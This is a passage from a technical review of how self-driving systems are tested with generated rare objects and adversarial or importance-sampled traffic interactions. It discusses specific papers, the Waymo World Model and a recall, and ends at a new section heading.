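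Each added rule for classifying scenarios multiplies the number of classes. Thirteen types of geometry, eight patterns of yielding, six possible orders of three actions and four combinations of beliefs make 2,496 classes. A set of 300 tests that includes every type of geometry covers 100% of the classes under the first rule alone, but at most 12% under all four. Risk categories for language-model agents, such as data leaks or unauthorised payments, are even coarser because they are usually defined by the harm rather than the exchange that led to it.

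One way to choose between the rules is to check whether situations in the same category turn out alike. Roßberg and colleagues did this for their motorway clips by looking at whether the vehicle at the centre of each clip went on to keep its lane, change left or change right. They measured how mixed these outcomes were within each category using entropy, which is zero if all the vehicles did the same thing and 1.585 if the three outcomes were equally common. On clips the network had not seen in training, the average entropy was 0.56 with 64 categories and 0.35 with 253. The finer division was better by this standard but needed far more data. A three-second clip is probably too short to contain a gap that closes, opens and closes again, whatever the number of categories.

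When testing an agent, the outcome that matters is whether the agent handles the situation. If it passes some tests in a class and fails others, the developer learns little about that class from a single test and has reason to divide it further. But the next version of the agent may fail in different places, so classes that suited the old version can be too broad for the new one. If the developer then changes the list of classes, the new coverage score can't be compared with the old one unless someone re-sorts the earlier tests into the new classes.

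## Experiments with generated rare objects

Rare objects are easier to simulate than rare interactions, because a developer can add an object to a scene without modelling how anyone responds to it. Most of the published experiments concern the software that recognises objects in a self-driving car's sensor data. Researchers add artificial objects to recordings of ordinary streets, train a detector on the altered recordings, and then test it on real objects. If the detector now finds objects it used to miss, the artificial ones were realistic enough to be useful for training.

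### Painting unusual objects into street scenes

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises and assigns it to a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". During training it learns to treat everything outside its list of classes as background, so it may not report a sofa on the road at all. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tried to correct this in five steps:

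1. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene. It listed 90, of which 62 are animals. The others include a sofa, a tyre, a vacuum cleaner and a "monster".
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion painted these objects into street photographs, either over something already there, such as a car, or onto an empty piece of road.
3. Another model, Grounding DINO, which searches a picture for whatever a text prompt names, checked each result. If it found the new object, it drew a tight box around it. If it found nothing, the researchers dropped the label. If it found a car where there should have been a penguin, they restored the original picture.
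4. The researchers trained detectors on the altered photographs, with one extra class for all unknown objects.
5. They tested the detectors on photographs of real unusual objects, none of which they had used in training.

The main training set had 10,702 photographs from NuImages, a collection of street scenes, with labels for 82,197 ordinary road users and 15,604 painted objects. For the headline results, the researchers added 2,975 photographs from German cities, containing another 5,568 painted objects.

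The test photographs came from *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark that combines three older collections. RoadObstacle mostly shows small objects on a road, RoadAnomaly contains pictures from the web, some of them showing flocks of sheep, and Fishyscapes shows small objects on streets. The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms. This version of AP also rewards boxes that fit closely.

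| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, which searches for objects by text prompt | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| DINO-DETR (small version) with painted objects | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| DINO-DETR (large version) with painted objects | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| Grounding DINO with painted objects | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

Adding the painted objects to the small DINO-DETR's NuImages training data raised its AP from 12.0 to 48.7 on RoadObstacle and from 2.4 to 26.0 on RoadAnomaly. This is the clearest evidence that the painted objects helped. A quarter of them was enough for most of the gain. Recognition of ordinary road users fell slightly, from 40.4 to 38.7.

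AP doesn't show how many mistakes remain. In a separate comparison on the 557 objects in RoadObstacle, the detector found 142 without the painted objects and 474 with them, but its false alarms rose from 144 to 471. On RoadAnomaly, it found 419 objects with the painted objects instead of 445 without them, and improved only because its false alarms fell from 6,772 to 1,222.

The checks in step three were essential. Of the 9,952 cars that Stable Diffusion was supposed to replace, 1,307 were still cars afterwards. When Ilyas and colleagues used the original boxes instead of the tight ones, AP on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9 to 1.3. Anyone who generates rare objects in bulk therefore also needs a reliable way to check what the generator produced.

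Twenty of the 90 listed objects also appear in the test photographs, which might have given the detectors an unfair advantage. The researchers removed those 20 and retrained the detectors. As a control, they instead removed 20 objects that appear in none of the tests. On Lost and Found, another set of real road obstacles, the score of the small DINO-DETR fell from 32.0 to 30.5 without the overlapping objects and to 31.5 without the control objects. Grounding DINO's score fell from 29.2 to 25.6 without the overlapping objects and to 25.1 without the control objects. The variety of the list seems to matter more than whether it includes the objects in the tests.

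That is encouraging, but both detectors had already trained on large collections of general photographs, which include many animals and household items. The experiment suggests that a detector can learn to report animals and road debris without having seen painted versions of them. It provides less evidence about things that are rare in photographs of any kind.

### Adding weather and perspective

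Earlier methods often produced objects of the wrong size or in impossible places, and most of the streets they generated had clear weather. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both problems in *ClimaOoD*. Their detectors mark unusual pixels instead of drawing boxes around objects.

Generation starts from a map that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, building, sky and so on. Stable Diffusion turns the map into a new picture that keeps the street's layout but matches a description of the place, weather and time of day. Another component then selects a place for an object on a drivable surface and makes the object larger the closer it is to the camera. Stable Diffusion paints the object there, and a separate model traces its outline.

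The researchers made 10,230 training images in this way, covering 93 types of object, six kinds of place and six conditions, including fog, snow and night. They retrained four existing detectors on these images and compared each with its original version on four sets of real photographs. Average precision rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The average change was 2.9 points in the detailed results, although the paper's summary gives 3.25. The largest gain, from 71.6 to 78.9, was on RoadAnomaly.

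These gains are much smaller than those of Ilyas and colleagues, but the comparison was also harder because at least two of the four original detectors had already learned from artificial objects made by simpler methods. The researchers also trained these two on an equal number of images showing only city streets in clear weather. On one set of web photographs, that raised AP from 89.4 to 90.2 for one detector and from 88.5 to 89.8 for the other. Using all the places and weather conditions raised it to 91.3 and 91.1. The extra variety therefore helped a little, but the experiment does not separate the effect of weather from that of place.

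Liu and colleagues tested the effect of bad weather on 1,200 of their own generated images, which they had picked by hand. The four original detectors lost only 0.7 to 2 points of AP. Either the detectors handle rain and fog well, or the generated rain and fog obscure objects less than real rain and fog do. Telling which would require real photographs of unusual objects in bad weather, and nearly all of the real photographs show clear conditions.

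### Why success with objects can be checked

Researchers can test all this on real objects by placing them on a quiet road. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, did so with a team of four. Two people watched for traffic, one at each end of the road, while a third put down objects such as a chair or a computer monitor and the fourth drove past at up to 50 km/h. The car recorded the scene with cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The team staged 68 of the 70 recordings with unusual objects and came across the objects in the other two on public roads.

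Unlike a recorded interaction, a recording of a chair on the road stays useful when the driving software changes, as long as the sensors stay similar.

Several public test sets now exist. Nekrasov and colleagues compared their sources and sizes:

| Test set | Where the objects come from | Size of test portion |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | People placed them on real roads | 275 images |
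| Fishyscapes Static | Software pasted them into photographs | 1,000 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan: RoadObstacle21 | People placed them on real roads | 382 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan: RoadAnomaly21 | Photographs from the web | 100 images |
| CODA (original version) | Existing driving recordings | 1,500 images |
| Spotting the Unexpected | People placed nearly all of them on real roads | 8,022 lidar scans |

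These sets are small, and they do not all measure the same thing. For example, CODA includes traffic cones and barriers that may have been in a detector's training data. The sets also do not show how often each object appears on roads, because the researchers chose most of the objects.

One half of Fishyscapes tests detectors on pasted objects, and the other half tests them on real ones. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists scores for nine detectors on both, and seven of them did worse on the real objects. Two of those seven, PEBAL and RPL, had learned from pasted objects. They scored 92.1 and 92.5 on the pasted test, but only 58.8 and 70.6 on the real one. A developer with only the pasted test would have rated the two detectors about equal and greatly overestimated how well they detect real objects.

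Part of the gap may come from differences in the objects and streets rather than from the pasting. The gap was also small for the newest detector in the comparison, *OoDDINO*, which scored 95.3 on pasted objects and 93.1 on real ones. Still, the evidence for training on artificial objects is much better than the evidence for testing on them. An artificial object that looks slightly wrong can still be useful for training, but a detector may pass a safety test because of that flaw.

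### The Waymo World Model

A car can't drive through a painted photograph. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates what a car's sensors would receive as it moves. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The resulting simulator can generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded.

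Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the car's own driving actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead when it actually yielded. They can change the layout of the scene, including roads, traffic lights, and the position and behaviour of other road users. They can describe changes in words, such as a different time of day, snow, or an entirely invented scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded in the same place.

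Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a tornado, a tumbleweed the size of a car, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. They leave little doubt that the simulator can produce rare objects on demand. But the announcement gives no figures on how many kinds of object the simulator can produce, how often it fails to follow a request, or whether success with a simulated elephant predicts success with a real one. Waymo published only examples that worked, whereas Ilyas and colleagues reported 1,307 cars that did not turn into something else.

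One of the examples appears to be an interaction, in which the Waymo car avoids a vehicle coming towards it in the wrong direction. The simulation begins with a real event and then switches to generated camera and lidar images. The announcement also shows a reckless driver leaving the road.

These examples show that the simulator can depict dangerous driving and keep generating plausible images after the car departs from the original recording. They do not show how the other driver chooses what to do. Suppose an engineer uses layout control to send a vehicle the wrong way down a street along a fixed path. For the car under test, that vehicle is a fast-moving rare object. A real driver who notices the mistake might brake, or swerve to the same side as the car trying to avoid them. The engineer can script that swerve too, but must know in advance when a driver would swerve and what the car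 under test would be doing at that moment.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that log replay is insufficient and that traffic in Waymo's simulations reacts naturally when the car brakes or swerves. It cites the World Model here but gives no measurements of how closely these reactions match those of real drivers. Other researchers have made such measurements for other simulators.

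Interactive scenes can also be difficult to simulate because of their length. A simulated elephant can test a detector within a second or two, but a scene in which two drivers keep changing their minds takes much longer. Waymo gives the example of negotiating passage through a narrow lane, and says that longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable. It has a more efficient version of its simulator for such scenes.

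### Objects that nobody listed

ChatGPT's list of 90 objects includes a manatee and a platypus but not a mattress or a ladder. A longer list would help, but as with a list of scenario classes, you can't tell from the list what is missing. The check in step three narrows the choice further, because Grounding DINO has to find each painted object by name. The pipeline drops the objects that Grounding DINO can't recognise, which may be among the most useful ones to train on.

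One way around this is to generate shapes that don't represent any particular object. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took ordinary lidar scans, chose a random patch of road in each, and raised some of its points into a smooth, irregular bump. They labelled the bump as an unknown object and trained a detector on the altered scans. The detector reached an AP of 61.3 on the test scans of Spotting the Unexpected, more than ten times the previous best. The first detectors that Nekrasov and colleagues tried had scored between 0.1 and 5.2.

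The bumps do not fully explain the result, because Li and colleagues also changed how the detector corrects for some classes being far more common than others. The result still shows that a detector can find a real object on the road that nobody thought of beforehand. The method suits things that stick up from the road surface, but it would not produce a hole, a cable hanging across the street or a sheet of water.

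### Implausible placement and sensor artefacts

Ilyas and colleagues put objects at random positions on the free road, while Liu and colleagues scaled objects according to their distance. Without this perspective rule, the correlation between detectors' uncertainty on Liu and colleagues' generated images and on real ones fell from 0.86 to 0.77. The rule covers an object's size, but not how it got there. A sofa on a motorway has usually fallen off something, so a generator that adds only the sofa leaves out much of the danger, which may include a van on the hard shoulder ahead and other drivers already swerving.

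Generated objects can also carry traces of how they were made. Pasted objects often differ from their surroundings in brightness and colour, and a detector can learn to spot the difference instead of the object. Testing on real, unedited photographs guards against this. A simulator that generates the entire scene avoids visible seams but may have other faults. When Google DeepMind released Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, in October 2026, it acknowledged that objects and visual details can drift over time (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). A tumbleweed that changes shape as the car approaches would test the car on a problem that real tumbleweeds don't cause.

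Simulated lidar has to be even more accurate than simulated camera images. A scan in Spotting the Unexpected has about 100,000 points, and only a few dozen belong to the unusual object. A simulator that gives a distant tyre 40 points instead of 15 makes the test much easier, even if the camera image looks perfect. The World Model derives its lidar from Genie's training on ordinary video, and Waymo has not published a comparison of generated and real lidar returns from the same rare object.

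### Detection without a correct response

The scores in these experiments measure only detection. They do not measure whether the car brakes, steers around the object or drives over it, or whether it brakes for one of the 471 false alarms. A car can detect a hazard without stopping for it, as an empty Waymo car did on 20 April 2026 when it came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as a temporary remedy, restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

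Two months earlier, Waymo had shown simulated scenes that included a flooded suburban cul-de-sac, but the fault appeared on faster roads. If a scenario list had only one class for flooded streets, both kinds of road would have counted as covered. The recall report does not mention simulation, so it remains unknown whether Waymo had simulated a flood on a faster road and, if so, how the car responded.

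Stopping is not always the right response either. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). Whether a car should stop, turn around or drive slowly past the water depends partly on what the drivers behind it do once it slows down.

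## Experiments that generate rare traffic interactions

To test how a driving agent handles rare behaviour by other drivers, a simulator has to generate that behaviour. Researchers mainly use importance sampling or adversarial search. Importance sampling simulates rare behaviour more often than it occurs in real traffic, then corrects for the difference to estimate how often the agent would crash. Adversarial search looks for behaviour that makes the agent fail, and penalises behaviour that seems implausible. It finds failures quickly but does not estimate how often they would occur.

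### How importance sampling works

Let p(x) be the probability of an episode x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in a simulation that makes dangerous behaviour more common. After n simulated episodes, the estimated crash rate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [ crash(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ]

where crash(xᵢ) is 1 if episode i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. The ratio p/q is the importance weight. If the simulator produces an episode 1,000 times as often as ordinary traffic would, a crash in that episode counts as a thousandth of a crash.

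The tester does not need to know how the agent makes its decisions, because the agent's choices contribute the same factors to p and q. These factors cancel in the weight, leaving only the factors for moves that the simulator has made more or less likely.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 10,000 encounters, the agent crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins, and it never crashes otherwise. Its crash rate is then one in a million, and plain simulation would need 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator instead generates the cut-in in half of all encounters, the agent crashes about once every 200 runs. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 20,000 runs yield 100 crashes, and the estimate is

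100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

or one in a million. With 100 crashes the standard error is about 10%, just as it would be after 100 million plain runs, so the test is 5,000 times as fast.

The estimated crash rate is proportional to the assumed frequency of the cut-in. If real drivers cut in like this once in 1,000 encounters, the true crash rate is one in 100,000, but the calculation still gives one in a million. The results would not reveal this tenfold error, and further runs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

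If the model of ordinary driving gives a behaviour zero probability, the simulator never produces it. A tester could force the behaviour, but its weight would be zero, so any resulting crashes would add nothing to the estimated rate.

The method can also fail when the model can produce a dangerous behaviour that the tester has not made more common. Suppose the agent also crashes once in a million encounters when the car ahead brakes gently, which the tester considered harmless. The true crash rate is now two in a million. Only about 10,000 of the 20,000 runs are encounters without the cut-in, so there is a 99% chance that the test contains no such crash and the estimate stays at about one in a million, half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single crash with a weight of about two raises the estimate to roughly 101 in a million, which makes the method correct on average.

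### Occasional adversaries on a simulated motorway

An episode in real traffic contains many moves, and the weights of all the altered moves are multiplied together. If the weights are independent and each has a mean of one and a standard deviation of one, the product of ten has a standard deviation of about 32. With 90 weights, the standard deviation is about 35 trillion, and a few enormous weights determine the whole estimate.

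Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by altering as few moves as possible. They first built a simulated motorway from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Once a second, each simulated vehicle randomly selected one of 33 moves, based on how often the recorded drivers had made each move in the same situation. The moves were a left lane change, a right lane change, and 31 rates of braking and acceleration.

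They then gave every possible move a score:

criticality = probability that a driver makes the move × probability that the move leads to a crash with the agent

The cut-in from the earlier example would have a criticality score of 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. A common but harmless move scores zero, and so does a deadly move that no driver makes. Each second, the simulator adds up the scores of each nearby vehicle's possible moves and picks the vehicle with the highest total. If that total is above a threshold, the simulator takes control of the vehicle. With probability ε it draws the vehicle's move from ordinary behaviour, and otherwise it draws a move in proportion to the scores. All other vehicles drive normally.

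To calculate criticality, the simulator must predict how the agent will respond. Feng and colleagues made this prediction using a simple rule-based driver, called a surrogate model. If the surrogate is a poor match for the agent, the test becomes less efficient, but setting ε above zero limits this loss.

They tested two simulated agents and counted how many 400-metre drives it took to estimate each crash rate to within 30%:

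| Agent under test | Drives in plain simulation | Drives with steering | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| Trained by trial and error | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |

The simulator controlled only about 1.5 of the roughly 90 moves that nearby vehicles made in each drive. This made the second agent crash about once every 22 drives, compared with about once every six million in plain simulation. After weighting, the agent's rates for five types of crash were within 30% of those from plain simulation.

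Both simulations used the same model of human drivers, so this agreement shows that the correction works, not that the simulated drivers are realistic. Feng and colleagues also compared the simulated drivers with recordings and found similar speeds and following distances. But a model could match these features of ordinary driving and still produce dangerous cut-ins too often or too rarely.

Some of the crashes were real interactions. In one, a car cut in, and the agent moved left to avoid it just as that car moved back to the left. The crash would not have happened if the agent had stayed in its lane. But the simulated drivers complete every lane change within one second and choose each move only from the current positions and speeds, so they cannot abandon a lane change halfway or act impatiently after being blocked for ten seconds.

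### Learning from critical moments only

A computer can learn how likely each move is to cause a crash through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out moves and receives a reward when it succeeds. Here, success means causing a crash. Nearly every simulated drive ends without one, so the computer rarely receives a reward, and learning these probabilities is also a rare-event problem.

Feng, Liu and colleagues introduced a remedy in *Nature* in 2023, called dense reinforcement learning, which leaves the uneventful parts of each drive out of the training data. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a simplified version that stores one number for every combination of situation and move. It has four steps:

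1. Start each simulated drive in a critical situation, meaning one in which a surrogate model could go on to crash.
2. Let the vehicles drive on and record what happens.
3. Remove the moments that are not critical and join the remaining ones together.
4. If the drive ended in a crash, pass the reward back along the shortened sequence and update the estimates for those moments only.

If 12 seconds of a ten-minute drive are critical and each step lasts one second, the reward passes back through 12 steps instead of 600. The method counters the curse of rarity by removing the noise that the uneventful seconds would add.

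Yang and colleagues also criticise the 2021 experiment for using a single surrogate. If the real agent can crash in situations that the surrogate handles safely, the simulator will rarely test those situations and may underestimate the crash rate, as in the example of gentle braking. They therefore combine several surrogates and adjust the mix to match the agent's results as the test proceeds. In simulated overtaking with three vehicles, this was more efficient than both plain simulation and the 2021 method. But a situation still counts as critical only if at least one surrogate could crash in it, so the method can still miss situations where a new agent fails and all the surrogates succeed.

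### Comparing simulated crashes with police records

If a model of human driving is realistic, simulated drivers should crash about as often as real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compares the two crash rates for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

Their simulator, NeuralNDE, uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. Every 0.4 seconds, it jointly predicts the next moves of up to 32 vehicles from their past movements. On its own, the network caused far too many crashes because its training data was almost all normal driving. The researchers therefore added a component that checks the predicted moves for conflicts. It lets a conflict go ahead with a certain probability and otherwise passes the moves to another network that makes them safe.

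In about 15,000 simulated hours, vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in real traffic. The types and severity of the crashes also resembled those in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

Yan and colleagues adjusted the probability of letting a conflict go ahead until the simulation fitted the real crash rate and mix of crash types, so the close match on those measures is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulator can reproduce a known crash record, but the match doesn't show that it can predict an unknown one. The agreement on crash severity and near misses is stronger evidence, since the researchers do not list these among the targets of the adjustment. A better test would be to predict crashes at a roundabout whose crash record was not used to build the simulator. They simulated a second roundabout, in Germany, but compared only normal driving there.

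Few places have enough crashes for even this comparison of crash types. The Ann Arbor roundabout had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, and its rate per mile was nearly 200 times the average that Yan and colleagues give for human drivers. Collecting enough crashes on an ordinary street would take far longer.

The records also describe human drivers interacting with each other. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may behave differently around a self-driving car, so matching the historical crash rate does not show that the simulated drivers would respond to the agent under test as real drivers would.

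NeuralNDE produces crashes at their natural rate, so it does not by itself make testing faster. Yan and colleagues propose using it in importance sampling as the model of ordinary driving, replacing the simpler model from 2021.

### Searching for behaviour that causes failure

An adversarial search looks for the moves that would most plausibly lead to a crash. By Bayes' rule,

P(move | crash, history) ∝ P(crash | move, history) × P(move | history)

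where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side multiplies the danger of a move by its plausibility, which is the same product as criticality. But importance sampling draws moves at random and keeps track of how much it has changed their probabilities. A search picks the best-scoring move each time and keeps no such record. If it causes a crash in 80% of runs, that says nothing about how often the agent would crash on the road.

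Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) simplify this formula in *SaFeR*. A network trained on recorded traffic ranks 3,969 possible moves, each a combination of acceleration and turning rate. Twice a second, SaFeR takes the 20 most likely moves for one chosen vehicle, which the researchers call a trust region, and selects the one that brings the vehicle closest to the agent. Another network estimates whether the agent could still avoid a collision. If SaFeR has an alternative, it rejects any move that would make a collision inevitable.

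SaFeR was tested in two ways on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public recordings. When the target car repeated its recorded movements, SaFeR's vehicle hit it in 76.1% of scenes. When a driving program that could react controlled the target car, it got through 86.5% of scenes safely. An older method, ADV-BMT, hit the target car in 91.5% of scenes when that car repeated its recorded movements, but the driving program got through only 32.4% of ADV-BMT's scenes safely, which suggests that many of the collisions were unavoidable.

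Neither number measures how well SaFeR finds faults in an agent that reacts. The collision rate comes from runs in which the car could not brake or swerve. The solution rate uses an agent that can react, but it rises as the agent passes more scenarios, so an empty road would get a perfect score.

*ScenePilot* (2026), by Ruan, Wang and colleagues, looks for collisions that the agent could physically avoid but doesn't. It uses reinforcement learning to train one main adversary, normally to increase the danger. When escape is physically impossible or about to become so, the training switches to making escape possible again. The method calculates whether escape is possible from distances, speeds and the limits of braking and steering.

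The researchers tested three agents in the simulator CARLA, in eight kinds of traffic situation such as lane changes and red-light running. The agents crashed in 89.3% of the runs generated by the researchers' method, compared with 83.1% for the highest rate among seven other methods. However, the agents received only four inputs: the distance to the next point on their route, their forward speed, their turning speed and whether there was a vehicle in front, so they could hardly have anticipated a car approaching from the side.

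More capable agents crashed much less often. CARLA's built-in Autopilot crashed in 11% of 100 left-turn scenarios, even though Ruan and colleagues had generated them with Autopilot driving. Two neural-network drivers, AIM-BEV and TransFuser, crashed in 15% and 16%, while a simpler rule-based agent crashed in 77%. A scenario generator's collision rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states which agent was driving.

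Retraining one of the three original agents on these scenarios reduced its crash rate in test scenarios on new routes from 85.4% to 7.2%. Training on scenarios from a competing generator, ChatScene, reduced the rate to 13.4%. The test scenarios also came from scenario generators, so the improvement may not carry over to traffic with human drivers.

A tree search can plan several moves ahead. Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, used one to control a single vehicle in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The search builds a tree of possible sequences of steering and acceleration, and repeatedly chooses which branch to explore by the score

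Q + C × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average value so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has reached the point where the branch begins, and C is a constant. Branches with few trials get a bonus, which encourages exploration. Deeper in the tree, or after enough trials, the search subtracts this term instead, so that it favours branches that have done well consistently. A collision raises a branch's value, while harsh acceleration, sharp turns and small safety margins lower it.

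On maps of four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong, 85% of searches found a collision, compared with 75.6% without the penalties for unrealistic driving. When the vehicle followed SUMO's standard driving rules instead, it never crashed. In the searches, it crashed into surrounding traffic that reacted to it by those same rules. The experiment therefore shows that the search can cause collisions in simulated traffic, but it doesn't show that the search can find faults in a self-driving car.

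A search that always selects the most dangerous scenarios may keep finding the same crash. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best scenarios found so far. This version groups scenarios by the angles at which the vehicles meet and keeps the most dangerous one in each group. In a typical run at a simulated intersection, it found four scenarios, each with a different collision geometry. A version that grouped scenarios by speed and timing found six scenarios but only two geometries.

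In these scenarios, however, each of the two vehicles follows a fixed path at a constant speed. The search varies only the times at which they enter the intersection and the other vehicle's speed. Since neither vehicle reacts to the other, the scenarios contain a rare moving object rather than a rare interaction.

### What the realism scores measure

All four search methods aim for realistic and varied scenarios, but they mean different things by both words:

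| Method | What counts as realistic | What counts as diverse |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR (Cui and colleagues) | Each move is among the 20 likeliest; speeds and accelerations resemble recordings | Not scored |
| ScenePilot (Ruan and colleagues) | The agent could physically have avoided the collision | Many combinations of danger and room to escape |
| Tree search (Li, Deng and Sun) | Smooth driving and adequate safety margins | Many new collision paths per search |
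| Genetic algorithm (Javanmardi and colleagues) | Speeds and entry times stay within set limits | Different collision angles |

None of these diversity scores measures the order in which the parties act or who yields to whom. A search could therefore score well by repeating the same interaction between two drivers at many angles.

Physical limits are a weak test of realism, because a driver who chases the agent across three lanes may still obey the laws of physics. Smooth driving can even be less realistic, since a panicking driver may brake and steer violently. Li, Deng and Sun report that their penalties led the search to rely mostly on hard braking, and say that this matches how real collisions happen. They used Hong Kong's collision records to choose the locations, but did not compare their simulated manoeuvres with those in the records.

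SaFeR comes closest to testing whether a human would drive the same way. Its network scored 0.773 out of 1 on Waymo's standard measure of realism, but Cui and colleagues measured this before steering the vehicle towards a collision. For the steered vehicle, they compared only the overall distributions of speed and acceleration with recordings. Those distributions reveal little about timing, because a sharp lane change can have the same speed and acceleration whether it is into an empty lane or directly in front of another car.

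The size of the trust region strongly affects how often SaFeR causes a collision. It did so in 20.3% of scenes when it could choose only from the ten most likely moves, and in 76.1% when it could choose from the top 20. Allowing 50 moves raised the rate only to 79.4% but roughly tripled the gap between simulated and recorded speeds. Twenty is therefore a sensible compromise, but most of the collisions with 20 depended on at least one move from outside the top ten.

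A sequence of fairly likely moves can also be very unlikely as a whole. Suppose drivers choose one of the moves ranked 11 to 20 in 9% of cases. If the choices are independent, eight such moves in a row, or four seconds of driving, would happen about once in 230 million attempts. The trust region doesn't limit how unlikely a sequence can be, because it applies to each move separately.

Even a correct calculation of the sequence's probability would depend on the network's own probabilities, which are least reliable for rare behaviour because a network trained on ordinary driving has seen few examples of it. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, note that such a model tends to generate safe, ordinary movements, and they had to steer theirs towards dangerous ones. They argue that the result stays realistic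 because the steering works within what the model has learned. Yan and colleagues' work suggests otherwise, since their network learned normal driving well but produced far too many crashes until they corrected it.

Traffic recordings may contain too few examples of a rare interaction to show how often it happens. Feng and colleagues had about 14,000 lane changes, which they divided by speed, distance and the number of neighbouring vehicles. If a dangerous kind of lane change appears once among them, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about one-fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times that rate. If it never appears, then by the rule of three its frequency could be as high as about three in 14,000. Any lower estimate from a model comes from its assumptions about how to fill gaps in the data. In an importance-sampling test, an error in the estimated frequency would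 carry over into the crash rate. In an adversarial search, the same error could lead the simulator to reject a real behaviour or accept one that no driver would show.

Comparing simulated behaviour with real crashes can give better evidence. *RCG* (2025) combines ordinary driving data with crash recordings and scores a simulated adversary by how closely its behaviour resembles that seen in crashes. Agents trained against these adversaries had success rates 9.2% higher on average. Crash recordings can show whether a human driver could make a manoeuvre. To estimate a rate, the tester also needs to know how often drivers make it without crashing, which the recordings cannot show.

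### How many parties influence each other

None of the four search methods steers more than one vehicle. Feng and colleagues also steer at most one at a time, and point out that about 91.5% of deaths in American road crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles. But a third vehicle can help cause a crash without being hit, by blocking the only escape route or by braking and making another driver swerve.

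The simulator can still produce three-party conflicts, because it may steer different vehicles one after another. In one crash, the agent changed lanes to avoid a car cutting in, then hit a second car that was also cutting in. The agent responded to both drivers, but there is no sign in the simulation that the two drivers influenced each other.

Adding traffic does not necessarily add interactions. Ruan and colleagues put 30 and then 50 extra vehicles around their adversary in the left-turn scenarios, and the average collision rate rose only from 89% to 91%. The extra vehicles changed the timing and filled some gaps, but the danger still came mainly from one driver. Li, Deng and Sun simulated Hong Kong traffic in which one car's braking can spread to the cars behind it, but they do not report how many collisions depended on this.

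NeuralNDE models interaction most fully, because it predicts the moves of all vehicles in the roundabout together. But the comparisons with real traffic mostly concern individual vehicles or pairs: speeds, distances to the nearest vehicle, and the time between one car leaving a spot and another entering it. A simulator could match real traffic on all of these measures and still mispredict what a third driver does when two others both hesitate.

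Feng and colleagues say that extending their method to several adversaries at once is straightforward. The formula stays the same, although two vehicles with 33 moves each have 1,089 combinations every second. Estimating how often two drivers make rare moves together is harder. Their simulated drivers choose independently within each second, so if each swerves dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities, both swerve at the same moment once in 100 million. Real drivers may be reacting to the same hazard, such as a mattress in the road. If one driver's swerve is matched by the other's in one case out of ten, both swerve once in 100,000 opportunities, and the simulator's estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000.

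## Comparisons of simulated and recorded road users

Researchers can check simulated drivers by starting them in a recorded scene and comparing what they do next with what the real drivers did. The best-known test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Leading models do well on it, but they react much less reliably when the car under test departs from the recording, which is when developers most need simulated drivers.

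### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

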